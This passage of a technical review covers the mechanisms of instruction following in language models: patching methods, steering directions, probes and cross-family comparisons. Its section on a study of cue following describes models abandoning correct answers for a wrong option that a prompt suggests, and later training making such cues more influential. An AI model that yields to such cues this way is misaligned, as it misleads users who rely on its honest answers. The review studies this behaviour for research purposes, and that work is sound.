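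If this is what happened, the published values show how many samples met the condition. For layers 3 and 7 on the flying question, a pair the authors highlight, the share was 39% in the supervised 1B model and about half in the preference-tuned one. For the pair in the first row of the table it was 57%, so the large average gain must have come from a minority of samples with big improvements or from many with small ones. Some pairs had higher shares, such as 88% for layers 3 and 14 on antonyms in the supervised model. But that pair's average gain was the same as layer 3's alone, and a second patch that changes nothing produces a tie, which meets the condition.

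The evidence therefore supports superadditivity for some pairs of layers, but not as a general property of instruction vectors.

### Why a linear code can still interact

Even clear superadditivity would be compatible with linear representations. Suppose a and b are the state's projections on two different directions, both start at zero, and a later neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 3). One patch raises a by 2, and the other raises b by 2. Either patch alone gives ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, but both together give ReLU(4 − 3) = 1. The effects don't add because the neuron has a threshold, even though a linear probe could read a and b perfectly.

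Patches at two layers can also interact through attention. After a patch at layer 4, the query's tokens can get the instruction by attending to the filler in the layers just above. But the target prompt doesn't contain the instruction's words, so the filler's later states lack anything the model would have added by attending to those words. A second patch at layer 8 supplies some of this missing information. If a head needs the information from the first patch to use the information from the second, the patches will do more together than their separate effects suggest.

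Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the mathematics for small changes. If two patches change the states by δ₁ and δ₂, their joint effect on the output is approximately:

joint effect ≈ effect of δ₁ + effect of δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

H₁₂ measures how a change in one state alters the output's sensitivity to a change in the other. It would be zero if everything after the patched states were linear. If it is positive along the two changes, their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. This holds whether or not the states encode the instruction linearly.

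Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that superadditivity limits the linear representation hypothesis and makes ordinary causal graphs unsuitable. They reach the first conclusion by confusing how the model stores information with how later layers use it. The second is too strong, because a causal graph can include a node that switches on only when two others are both on. They are right to warn, though, that a test that changes one component at a time can miss a component that matters only when another is active.

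### Whether the state selects later heads

To find out how the model uses an instruction vector, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced paths through the model without changing any states. For a given prompt, they fixed the attention weights, the rescaling in each normalisation step and the on-or-off pattern of the neurons. With these fixed, every layer is a linear map, and the output is a sum over paths, each running from one prompt token through a series of heads and neurons.

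There are too many paths to examine them all, so for each head they followed only the token that received the most attention, and later the top two or three. They kept a path if it would place the right answer among the model's 100 highest-scoring tokens. Memory limits confined this work to the 1B models.

In most cases, more of these paths started at the last token of the instruction than at any other token. One exception was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'.", where the most paths started at the first full stop. This suggests that the model had already summarized the main request by that point.

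They also compared the attention heads on the paths for different instructions. The heads were similar in early layers and differed more in later ones. They take this as evidence that the instruction vector selects the later heads, and they think it gains this role only through instruction tuning.

The main text supports this with a table of Jaccard similarities (the number of heads active in both sets divided by the number active in either). But the table compares two tracing settings for the same task, following one token per head versus two, rather than the two tasks. One of the main figures shows head activity for several tasks side by side, and appendix tables compare the antonym and comparative instructions directly. The values below are for the last token of the instruction.

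| Model | Tokens followed per head | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Supervised | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Preference-tuned | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Base | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Supervised | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Preference-tuned | 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Early layers were indeed the most similar in every row, but the claim about tuning has less support. When the researchers followed two tokens per head, the base model's last six layers differed more between the tasks than those of either tuned model. The number of tokens followed also matters a great deal in late layers. For the same task, the one-token and two-token results had a similarity of only 0.24 to 0.48 in layers 14 and 15. This is lower than any similarity between the two tasks in layers 10 to 15, although the layer groups don't match exactly.

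The method also makes it likely that the late heads will differ somewhat between the two tasks. It keeps paths that favour the right answer, which is "slow" for one task and "faster" for the other, and the heads that promote these words could differ even if the instruction vector selected nothing. Because tracing fixes the attention weights, it also can't show how the instruction changes where the heads attend, which is one way the instruction could select a circuit.

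A patch could test the claim more directly. The researcher would run the model on the comparative instruction, replace the state at its full stop with the state from the antonym instruction, and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern. She would then remove those heads and check whether the patch still produced antonyms. Wessel ran this second kind of test by removing the retrieval heads, but for a rule learned from examples.

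### Errors in approximate patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that patching took about four hours per task for a 1B model and 24 hours for a 7B model, even though they tested only whole layers at one token. Researchers who want to test thousands of heads or neurons often use attribution patching instead. This method calculates how sensitive the output is to a small change in each component, then multiplies that sensitivity by the change that patching would make. One backward pass estimates the effect of patching each component.

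The estimate assumes that the sensitivity stays constant as the component changes. If the output were x² and a patch moved x from 1 to 3, the true effect would be 9 − 1 = 8. The sensitivity at x = 1 is 2, so attribution patching would multiply 2 by the change in x, which is also 2, and estimate an effect of 4, half the true effect.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch, not from the nonlinearity of the component. In three models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the component therefore miss most of the error. One that they tested produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

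They propose adding a second-order term:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component and H is the curvature of the output with respect to it. In the example above, the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to 8. Dividing the size of this correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1, as in this example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. A researcher can then screen all components with little compute and correct only the unreliable estimates. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into smaller steps. In Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

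Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied states directly, so these errors don't affect their patching results. Their path tracing has a related limitation, because its linear maps are valid only near the model's original state. Copying in the state from another instruction could move the model well outside that range.

The correction also treats each component separately. Measuring how components interact would require a separate calculation for every pair, which is impractical for a thousand heads. A search that ranks heads one at a time, whether by exact or corrected estimates, could therefore miss these interactions. Weight patching, which copies a component's parameters instead of its state, could also miss them when it tests components individually.

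## Finding the heads and neurons that form, route and execute an instruction

Patching a component can restore a behaviour even if the component only relays a signal from elsewhere. Suppose early neurons in an instruction-tuned model detect a request for capitals and write a signal of strength 10, and a middle head passes all of it on to the last token of the prompt. In the base model, the same neurons write a signal of strength 1 and the head passes on 80% of it, so 0.8 arrives. Patching the head's output from the tuned model into the base model raises the signal at the last token to 10. This makes the head look like the source, although training hardly changed it and mainly strengthened the signal from the neurons.

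Weight patching separates the head's contribution from the neurons' by copying parameters instead of states. Copying the tuned head's weights into the base model lets the head pass on everything it receives, but it still receives only 1, so the signal at the last token rises from 0.8 to 1. If we copy the tuned neurons' weights instead, the neurons write 10 and the base head passes on 8. Sun and colleagues introduced this method and applied it to base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B.

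They copy all of a neuron's weights, both those that determine how strongly it responds and those that set the vector it adds. For a head, they copy only the query and output weights, because the 24 heads in each layer of the 3B model share eight sets of key and value weights, and copying one set would alter three heads.

### A direction as the yardstick

A single neuron will rarely turn a whole reply into capitals, so the text the model writes is too coarse a measure for ranking neurons. Sun and colleagues instead measure how far each patch moves the base model's internal state towards the state of a model that is following the instruction. They build a vector for each instruction with the difference-in-means method of Stolfo and colleagues, using the tuned model's states. They take it from the layer where steering works best: layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, 20 of 32 in the 8B and 27 of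 40 in the 13B. Then they run a prompt containing the instruction through the base model, the tuned model and the patched base model, and compute the similarity S between each model's state at a fixed token and the vector:

restoration score = average over prompts of (S_patched − S_base) ÷ (S_tuned − S_base)

If the similarity is 0.20 in the base model, 0.70 in the tuned model and 0.25 after the patch, the component's new weights have closed 0.05 of the 0.50 gap, so the score is 0.1.

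The score averages ratios, so prompts on which the two models barely differ can dominate it. Suppose nine prompts each score 0.1. On a tenth, the patch again adds 0.05, but the gap between the models is only 0.01, so that prompt scores 5 and raises the average from 0.1 to 0.59.

Computing the exact score is feasible for heads, since the 3B model has only 672. Testing all of its roughly 229,000 neurons took 25 hours, and testing all the neurons in the 13B model took 20 days. For most of the neuron results, Sun and colleagues therefore use a gradient estimate that takes seconds to compute. It is similar to the one in attribution patching but is applied to weights. The estimate's top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the exact top 1,000 in the 3B model, 53% in the 8B and 49% in the 13B, although an appendix describes the same comparison as covering the top ten MLP layers. Either way, the neuron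 rankings are less certain in the larger models.

### Early neurons, middle heads and late neurons

Sun and colleagues ranked components by activation patching and by weight patching. For activation patching, they gave the base and tuned models the same prompt and copied one component's output from the tuned model into the base model. For the instruction to write in capitals, this method picked out mostly heads in the middle layers, along with some nearby neurons, while weight patching picked out mostly neurons in the early layers. The two lists overlapped little in any of the three models, as the relay example would lead us to expect if the heads pass on a signal that the neurons write.

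To test these roles, they either removed the top-ranked components from the tuned model or copied those components' tuned weights into the base model, then scored the replies with IFEval's program. The table shows the results for capitals in the 3B model. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the layer from which the yardstick is taken.

| Components | Effect of removing them | Effect of restoring them in the base model |
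|---|---|---|
| Heads before, ranked by activation patching | A few are enough to cut compliance sharply | Little compliance returns |
| Neurons before, ranked by weight patching | Compliance falls further | Much more returns than with the heads |
| Heads after | Some matter | Little returns |
| Neurons after | Compliance collapses quickly | A large part returns |

The relay example explains why the first group of heads is necessary but not sufficient for compliance, in the opening section's terms. Removing the head stops the signal, however strongly the neurons write it, so compliance fails. Restoring the head in the base model improves the head's weights, but there is little signal for it to relay.

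However, the design puts heads at a disadvantage. A restored head keeps the base model's keys and values, so the restoration omits any changes training made to them, which could affect what the head attends to in the instruction and what it copies. Sun and colleagues also restore fewer weights in the heads. Restoring 5% of the heads and 5% of the neurons in the 3B model restores about 26 million tuned weights in the heads and 106 million in the neurons. A fairer comparison would restore the same number of weights in each group. In Llama 2 13B, where every head has its own keys and values, a researcher could also restore each head completely.

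These objections affect the restoration results more than the removal results. But the removal results can also mislead, because IFEval's program checks only for capitals. It fails both a fluent model that ignores the instruction and a model so damaged that it repeats lower-case fragments. Sun and colleagues compare their rankings with random selections of components, which helps, but high-scoring late neurons could matter more than average for writing any text at all. Testing the damaged model on requests without a constraint would show whether they do.

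Removing more neurons also affected the early and late groups differently. Late neurons had roughly additive effects, with each removal doing some further damage. Early neurons acted together, so no single one accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set caused an abrupt collapse. A threshold would produce this pattern. For example, if ten neurons each contribute 1 and later components respond only to a total of at least 8, removing two neurons changes nothing and removing a third stops the behaviour.

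A graded measure is useful here because each of the ten neurons would raise the similarity a little, even though none could produce capitals on its own. But scoring neurons one at a time can still miss a neuron that works only alongside another tuned one.

Sun and colleagues also examined which of a neuron's weights matter. Each neuron in these models multiplies two readings of the residual stream, a "gate" reading and an "up" reading, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Ranking neurons by either reading alone recovered much of the full ranking, but ranking them by the added vector recovered far less. Restoring both readings worked best. So tuning seems to have changed when these neurons respond more than it changed what they add to the stream.

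### Tracing the heads' input

If the early neurons feed the middle heads, a search backwards from the heads should find the same neurons. For each of the 20 top-ranked heads, Sun and colleagues calculated which change in its input would most increase the similarity to the yardstick. They then ranked earlier neurons by how far their training had pushed the head's input in that direction. The table gives the share of overlap between these neurons and those that weight patching had found directly. The first number in each cell is for the best-matching head and the second is the average over all 20.

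| Instruction | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.41 |
| Quotation marks around the reply | 0.71 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.41 |
| No commas | 0.45 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.36 |
| A title | 0.44 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.58 / 0.39 |
| Several sections | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.45 / 0.34 |
| Highlighted passages | 0.49 / 0.31 | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.40 / 0.29 |
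| Average | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.34 | 0.54 / 0.37 |

Two random sets of a few thousand neurons would overlap by a few per cent at most, so these figures are far above chance. Capitals, the paper's main example, give the clearest result in all three models, and the other instructions fit the account less well.

The two rankings aren't independent, though. Both come from multiplying the same weight changes by gradients of the same similarity, so a neuron whose weights changed a lot will tend to rank highly in both. Some of the overlap therefore comes from the method itself. Tracing back from randomly chosen heads in the same layers would show how much.

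### What different instructions share

The pattern of routing heads, source neurons and execution neurons held across all six instructions, though the size of the effects varied. The top-ranked heads and neurons overlapped little between instructions. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction and tested the base model on all six, performance usually improved most on that instruction. It also improved somewhat on others, so the sets of neurons aren't fully separate.

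The limited overlap is evidence against one version of the general compliance direction, in which the most influential neurons mainly write a component shared by all instructions. Each yardstick would include that component, so the same neurons should have ranked highly for every instruction. The limited overlap also makes it less likely that the early neurons merely respond to the markers around a user's turn, which are the same for every instruction. A weaker shared component could still exist, and measuring the cosines between the six yardsticks would be a simple way to look for one.

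Restoring the top 5% of heads and neurons together recovered a substantial part of the tuned model's performance across the six instructions. In every Llama model, the components selected by weight patching did better than those selected by activation patching. But 5% of the 3B model's neurons is about 11,500, far too many for a person to read through as a circuit.

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models, taking each component mainly from whichever specialist model scored highest on it. Merging a code model and an instruction-following model this way gave a score of 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for a plain average of the two models' weights. The result is useful for merging models but is weaker evidence for the mechanism. The instruction-following model scored only 35.5 by itself, so preserving its components can't fully explain the merged model's score.

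### How much the yardstick decides

Sun and colleagues looked for components that move the model's state towards a direction, so their search could hardly have found any other kind. A head that attends to "capital letters" for each new word of the reply, without changing the state at the chosen token, would have an early-stage score of zero however much the model relied on it. The order of the stages is also partly a matter of definition, because they classify components before the direction's layer as suppliers and those after it as executors. The experiments do show which kinds of component matter at each stage.

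The choice of instructions is a greater limitation. IFEval has 25 kinds of instruction, and the study covers only the six for which the extraction method gave a usable direction. The directions for the other 19 were too weak to analyse, so the results don't rule out that a model follows those instructions without forming any compact state. When steered at the best layer for each of the six instructions, the base model matched the tuned model and sometimes slightly exceeded it. Selecting these six helps explain why steering looks so much better here than in the averages of Stolfo and colleagues.

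The yardstick may also measure something less abstract than Sun and colleagues suggest. They argue that the vectors aren't left over from the prompt's wording, because the vocabulary tokens closest to them are mostly unrelated to the instruction. That is true in early layers, but not at layers 25 and 30 of the 13B model, on either side of the layer they used. There, the vector for capitals is closest to tokens such as "capital", the vector for sections to "section" and the vector for quotation marks to "quote". A state that represents the topic of capitals, rather than the instruction, would give the same result. The failed word-exclusion vectors of Stolfo and colleagues seemed to represent a topic in this way.

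If the similarity is a cosine, as is usual, a component could also score well by removing unrelated information, without adding any about the instruction. For example, the state (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with the reference direction (1, 0). A patch that removes the 4 raises the cosine to 1, but the projection onto the reference direction is still 3.

The removal and restoration results still show that the selected components affect whether the model follows these six instructions, because IFEval's program scored the text, not the similarity. They don't show whether the components work through the direction. The early neurons could restore capitals by moving the model's state along that direction, or they could restore them by another route and also happen to move the state that way.

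### Attention to the instruction's words

If the middle heads route the instruction, they should attend to it. Sun and colleagues found that the ten most important heads in the tuned model attended to the instruction much more than the same heads did in the base model, and more than random heads did in the tuned model. Davidson and colleagues found that the effect of an instruction is spread over more heads than the effect of examples. This is compatible with the damage from removing a few heads, because they measured how much a head's output could add to a run without the instruction, while removal experiments measure how much a model loses without the head.

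An earlier study, *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), compared models before and after tuning. It used gradients to estimate how much each word of the prompt affected each word of the reply. Wu, Yao and colleagues concluded that tuning helps a model recognise the instruction in a prompt and keeps the reply dependent on it throughout. They also found that, after tuning, attention heads captured more relationships involving instruction verbs, such as "write", and that the MLP layers rotated existing knowledge towards tasks users ask for.

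The dependence throughout the reply limits what a method can show by measuring the state at one token. If the model keeps using the instruction as it writes, that state is only part of the mechanism.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how attention changed when an instruction was attached to a sentence. It changed in LLaMA, a base model, as well as in Alpaca and Vicuna, which were tuned from it. The difference shrank in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of the tuned models, so tuning extended the base model's existing response to the layers closest to the output. Attention weights show which tokens a head draws information from but not how it uses that information, so these results don't establish that the extra attention causes compliance.

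Intervening on attention comes closer, as when Kang and Kim raised compliance by strengthening the keys of the instruction's tokens. In the relay example, this is like making the head pass on more of what the neurons wrote. A steering vector instead adds the signal where the head would have delivered it, even if the neurons wrote nothing, so the two interventions should fail in different circumstances. A vector can still help when the early layers have encoded the instruction wrongly, which boosting attention can't fix. But a head that attends to the prompt can pick up details that an averaged vector lacks, such as which sentence the reply must end with.

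### Whether tuning builds the machinery or switches it on

Weight patching finds where training made two models differ, which may not be where the ability to follow instructions is. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that models trained on only one narrow task did much better than their base models at answering general requests. A base model may therefore already have most of the components it needs to follow instructions. If so, the early neurons that weight patching finds could be activating those components, and a comparison between base and tuned models would miss whatever the two have in common.

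*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with evidence from a related behaviour. It traces the heads that determine whether a model answers from its prompt or its stored knowledge when the two conflict. In three small models, the base and tuned versions used mostly the same heads in the same late layers, with overlaps of 0.60 to 0.82. Tuning had changed how much each head contributed. This task differs from following a formatting instruction, but in both the prompt has to override a default.

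*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, October 2026) shows how a format learned in training can reach the reply. Besides its key, each token has a value, the vector carrying the information that attention moves to later tokens. Models cache both to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Loos and Eberle trained copies of three instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to have particular habits, such as always answering in German or entirely in lower case. They then had the original model write replies using the trained copy's cache.

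The original model usually took on these habits when only the prompt's keys and values were copied from the trained copy. Lower case in Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, reaching only about 48%. In the reverse test, most of the habits disappeared when the trained copy used the original's cache. Skills mostly behaved differently. For instance, training a model to extract records as JSON changed how it generated the reply, and copying the cache didn't transfer the skill. That task requires finding the right content as well as formatting it, so it isn't comparable to a simple request for JSON.

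This study shows that a format can be fixed while the model processes the prompt, before the reply begins, and that a model without the extra training can then carry it out. Loos and Eberle compare this to a learned steering vector written into the prompt. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, especially those in the system prompt and the markers between the user's turn and the reply. The models relied less on the cache when they were trained with higher learning rates or when training updated all the weights. The results don't show how a model follows an instruction such as "in capital letters", because the habits came from training and the prompts didn't ask for them.

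To test written instructions in a similar way, a researcher could run one model on the Messi request with and without "in capital letters", then copy the keys and values of only the closing markers from the run with the phrase into the run without it. If the reply came out in capitals, the markers would carry enough of the instruction for the model to follow it without attending to the words themselves. If it didn't, the model probably needs to keep attending to those words.

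### A direction inside a circuit

For six formatting instructions in Llama models, instruction following could be both linear and distributed, with the direction as an intermediate product of a circuit that extends before and after it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose a version for whole tasks in which the intermediate state selects later heads, but this has weaker support.

On this account, a steering vector works because it enters the circuit halfway through and replaces the output of the earlier neurons and heads. That would also fit the observation that vectors from a tuned model work in its base model.

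Whether the early neurons work through the capitals direction still needs a direct test. A researcher could give the base model the tuned weights of those neurons, confirm that it writes in capitals, and then hold the projection on the capitals direction at the base model's usual level. If the capitals disappear, the neurons work through the direction; if they remain, the direction accompanies the behaviour but isn't needed to produce it. For the 19 kinds of instruction without a usable direction, the researcher could instead score each patch by how much it raises the probability of a compliant reply. Sun and colleagues note that weight patching doesn't depend on their direction-based measure, and this version could find a circuit that never forms a single direction.

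## What repeats and what changes from one model family to another

Sun and colleagues worked out their three stages on Llama models, and most other evidence on instruction following also comes from only one or two families. Only a few studies run the same test on several families, and those studies compare different properties, so models that agree on one may differ on another. For example, two models could both contain a readable signal for capitals but produce it with attention heads at very different depths.

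### Whether a signal can be read

Rocchetti and Ferrara ran the same probes on Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The study includes only one model from each family, and the models differ in size, so the results can't separate the effects of family and size. The table gives the average probe accuracy for each task.

| Task | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
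| Word exclusion | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| JSON format | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Word count | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Word inclusion | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Register | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Toxicity | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sentiment | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Topic | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The same three tasks were easiest in every model, and topic was always the hardest. On the easiest tasks, the smallest model did as well as the largest, perhaps because surface features such as length and braces are enough to solve them. On the four tasks about meaning and style, Llama was 8 to 12 points ahead of Qwen. This may be because Llama represents sentiment and topic better in any text, rather than because it has a better mechanism for following instructions.

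Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested whether the signals are specific to prompts with a constraint. For each task, they projected states onto the subspace that their erasure procedure had identified and measured the length of the result, which they call intensity. If the subspace consisted of a state's first two numbers, for instance, the state (3, 4, 12) would have an intensity of 5. They then compared intensity across correct replies, incorrect replies and open-ended text.

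In Llama, open-ended text had intensities near zero for nearly every task except topic and toxicity, while correct and incorrect replies had higher intensities and were well separated. In Qwen, open-ended text often had higher intensities than the constrained prompts, including on character count, word inclusion and JSON. Gemma was in between, with similar intensities for both kinds of text on several tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that Llama's signals are fairly specific to constraints, while Qwen's probes rely on general features of language.

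The Qwen result is weak evidence that the signal is unspecific. Intensity is a length, so it ignores which way the state points. Suppose the subspace has a single direction, on which correct replies project at 3, incorrect replies at 1 and open-ended text at −10. The open-ended text would have the highest intensity, 10, even though a probe would not classify it as a correct reply. The missing marker tokens in the open-ended prompts may also affect the three models differently.

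Llama also had the best general probe, which Rocchetti and Ferrara connect with its more specific signals. The three models rank in the same order on both measures, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and they also rank in that order by size. Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute some of the differences between models to architecture and others to scale, though they have no way to separate the two.

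Rocchetti and Ferrara compared the subspaces for different tasks and grouped the most similar ones. No two tasks had very similar subspaces in any model.

| Model | Groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Word inclusion, word exclusion, topic, toxicity; character count, word count, JSON, register, sentiment |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Character count; register, JSON, word inclusion, topic; toxicity, word exclusion, sentiment, word count |
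| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Word exclusion, toxicity; register, topic; word inclusion, sentiment; character count, word count, JSON |

The paper highlights two groupings of tasks as recurring across models, but only one of them appears in all three. Word exclusion and toxicity are grouped together in every model, while character count, word count and JSON fall into three different groups in Llama. If nine tasks were sorted at random into groups of these sizes, an average of 0.9 pairs would stay together in all three models, so one such pair is about what chance predicts. The groupings therefore give no real evidence of shared organisation across families.

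Erasing one task's information hurt another task's probe in only a few cases, and those cases also differed between models. In Gemma, the topic and word-count probes depended on information from several other tasks, while in Qwen the register probe did.

The result that repeats most convincingly across families is that probes for compliance did not transfer well to new kinds of instruction. Heo and colleagues found this in all four models they tested, which came from three families.

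### Whether a vector works, and at which layer

Stolfo and colleagues found that format vectors raised compliance in Phi, Gemma and Mistral models, and Sun and colleagues found the same in Llama models. Mistral's gains were the smallest in both the original experiment and the rerun.

A vector that works in two models may not represent the same thing in both. In the later layers of Llama 2 13B, the tokens closest to the capitals vector include "capital". In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, "capital" isn't among the ten closest tokens at any layer that Sun and colleagues list, and the closest tokens in the last of these layers are mostly short words such as "it", "he" and "of". The vector may represent the topic of capitals in Llama 2 and words likely to open the reply in the Llama 3 models. The vectors for quotation marks and sections don't differ in this way, since "quote" and "section" are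 prominent among their closest tokens in the later layers of all three models. The models' vocabularies also differ, with 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 and about 128,000 in the other two, which could affect which tokens are closest.

The best layer for steering was at a similar relative depth in all three Llama models: 61% of the way through the 3B model, 63% through the 8B and 68% through the 13B. The layers Stolfo and colleagues chose for making models write in capitals without a written instruction varied much more. They were 42% of the way through Gemma 2 2B, 67% through Gemma 2 9B and 88% through both Phi-3 Mini and Mistral 7B. The two Gemma models differ by 25 percentage points, so family alone doesn't explain the spread. Some of it may be noise, because they used few validation prompts to choose each layer.

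### Which heads matter

Attention heads can't be matched by number across model families, because each developer trains its base model from its own random starting weights. The fifth head in layer 14 of a Llama model, for example, has no counterpart in a Qwen model. Researchers can still compare how many heads a behaviour depends on, roughly where those heads are and what they do.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), the broadest comparison of this kind, studied a related behaviour. It examined why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue, such as "I think the answer is B", that points to a wrong one. A model should obey an instruction such as "Answer with B", but it should ignore a cue, which contains no request. In both cases, though, a few words in the prompt override what the model would otherwise have written, and attention heads have to carry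 information from those words to the reply.

One study used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example in which the same question has a wrong answer. A "flip" is a case where the model answers correctly without the cue but chooses the suggested wrong option with it. For each attention head, the researchers replaced its output at the last token of the prompt with its output from the run without the cue and counted how many flips this reversed. They then patched the eight heads that reversed the most flips together, using other flips as the test.

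In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the flips, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Llama, a fifth of the test flips were also used to select the heads, so its result may be slightly too high. The heads also worked across kinds of cue. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind out of the selection in two of the models, the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips for that kind.

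In three families, the behaviour depends largely on a few heads in the middle and late layers, but not at every model size. The effect was spread over more heads in Qwen2.5 14B than in Qwen2.5 7B. In Gemma 2 2B, seven heads reversed 80% of flips, but this figure covers only the user's suggestions.

The evidence about what the heads do is less complete. Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if it usually attends most to the letter of the suggested option, and a writer if patching it reverses many flips but it usually attends most to something else. Gemma 2 2B is the only model in which they tested whether the readers pass their signal through the writers. There, the writers also passed on the effect of three random heads from the same layers, so the path isn't specific to the readers. The heads played only a modest part when models gave free-form answers. The instruction to write in capitals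 also calls for a free-form answer, so these results are a poor guide to how many heads a model needs to follow it.

### Models built on the same base

Heads can be compared directly when two models come from the same base model. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, and it began to follow cues in chat format. Patching the eight heads they had found in Meta's instruction-tuned version reversed 54% to 73% of the new models' flips. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it followed cues. The heads therefore seem to predate instruction tuning. Pandere and colleagues found the same for heads that affect whether a model uses the prompt or stored knowledge.

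However, two models with the same base and the same heads can behave differently. Tulu 3 8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has the same Llama base as Meta's instruction-tuned model. On matched questions, a cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 15 to 16 percentage points more in Tulu than in Meta's model. Because the two models share an architecture and pretraining, this gap must come from later training. A difference between Llama and another family could also come from later training.

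Prompt format can also make tuning appear to have effects that it doesn't have. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested rarely answered correctly in chat format, which left few correct answers for a cue to change. In that format, tuning seemed to make four models follow cues more often. When the base and tuned versions both received plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. With plain text, tuning significantly reduced cue-following on matched questions in four of the six models but raised it from 33% to 43% in OLMo 2, which may reflect a difference between families. The OLMo 2 increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the models' generated text instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

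The final stage of reinforcement learning made cues more influential in both Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which have different base models. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers (10 to 15 of 32 in Tulu, 12 to 17 of 32 in OLMo) between the versions from before and after this stage, leaving everything else unchanged. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

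In the first round of controls for Tulu, some random sets of layers had effects just as large, but those sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. A second round excluded this layer from the random sets, and all 20 sets in each model then moved the effect by less than 30% of the gap. The change therefore involves particular layers, but in Tulu it can also act through layer 17. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 have the same developer and similar post-training recipes, so their agreement covers different base models but not very different recipes.

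Further training can change how well a model follows instructions. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, gave two Qwen and two Llama models extra training in mathematics or programming. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B on sample solutions to mathematics problems, its IFEval score fell 7.4 points by the first checkpoint they tested and 11.8 points in total by the end. Across 15 kinds of behaviour, including instruction following, training on sample solutions shifted scores by an average of 5.0 points, up or down, compared with 1.5 for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

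Elcock and colleagues also tracked internal directions for seven concepts, such as refusal and sycophancy, but not for instruction following, so the study can't show whether the drop in IFEval scores came with a weaker internal signal. It does show that the size of an internal change can be a poor guide to behaviour. During supervised training, the models' internal states moved steadily further from where they started, even when some behaviours partly recovered.

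### Whether the stages recur

The three stages are fairly consistent within the Llama family. Sun and colleagues tested the instruction to include a title, as well as the one about capitals, in all three model sizes. They removed and restored components before and after the layer where they take their measurement. In each model, the earlier heads were again necessary but not sufficient, while restoring the top-ranked neurons recovered much more.

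Tracing back from the heads also gave similar average overlaps at each model size, and these averages varied much less than the results for different instructions within one model. Some instructions still changed considerably between sizes. For example, the best overlap for the instruction asking for several sections was much higher in the 8B model than in the other two.

The tests outside Llama are much narrower. Sun and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 3B on capitals only, and ranked components from all layers together instead of dividing them into earlier and later groups.

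| Part of the account | Three Llama models | Gemma, Mistral and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Heads act as a bottleneck, while neurons supply and carry out the instruction | Supported for capitals and titles | Reported for capitals |
| The neurons that supply the signal are in early layers | Supported | Not tested separately |
| Later neurons turn the signal into text | Supported | Not tested separately |
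| Tracing back from the heads finds the same early neurons | Partly, for six instructions | Not reported |
| Different instructions use mostly different components | Supported for six instructions | Not tested |

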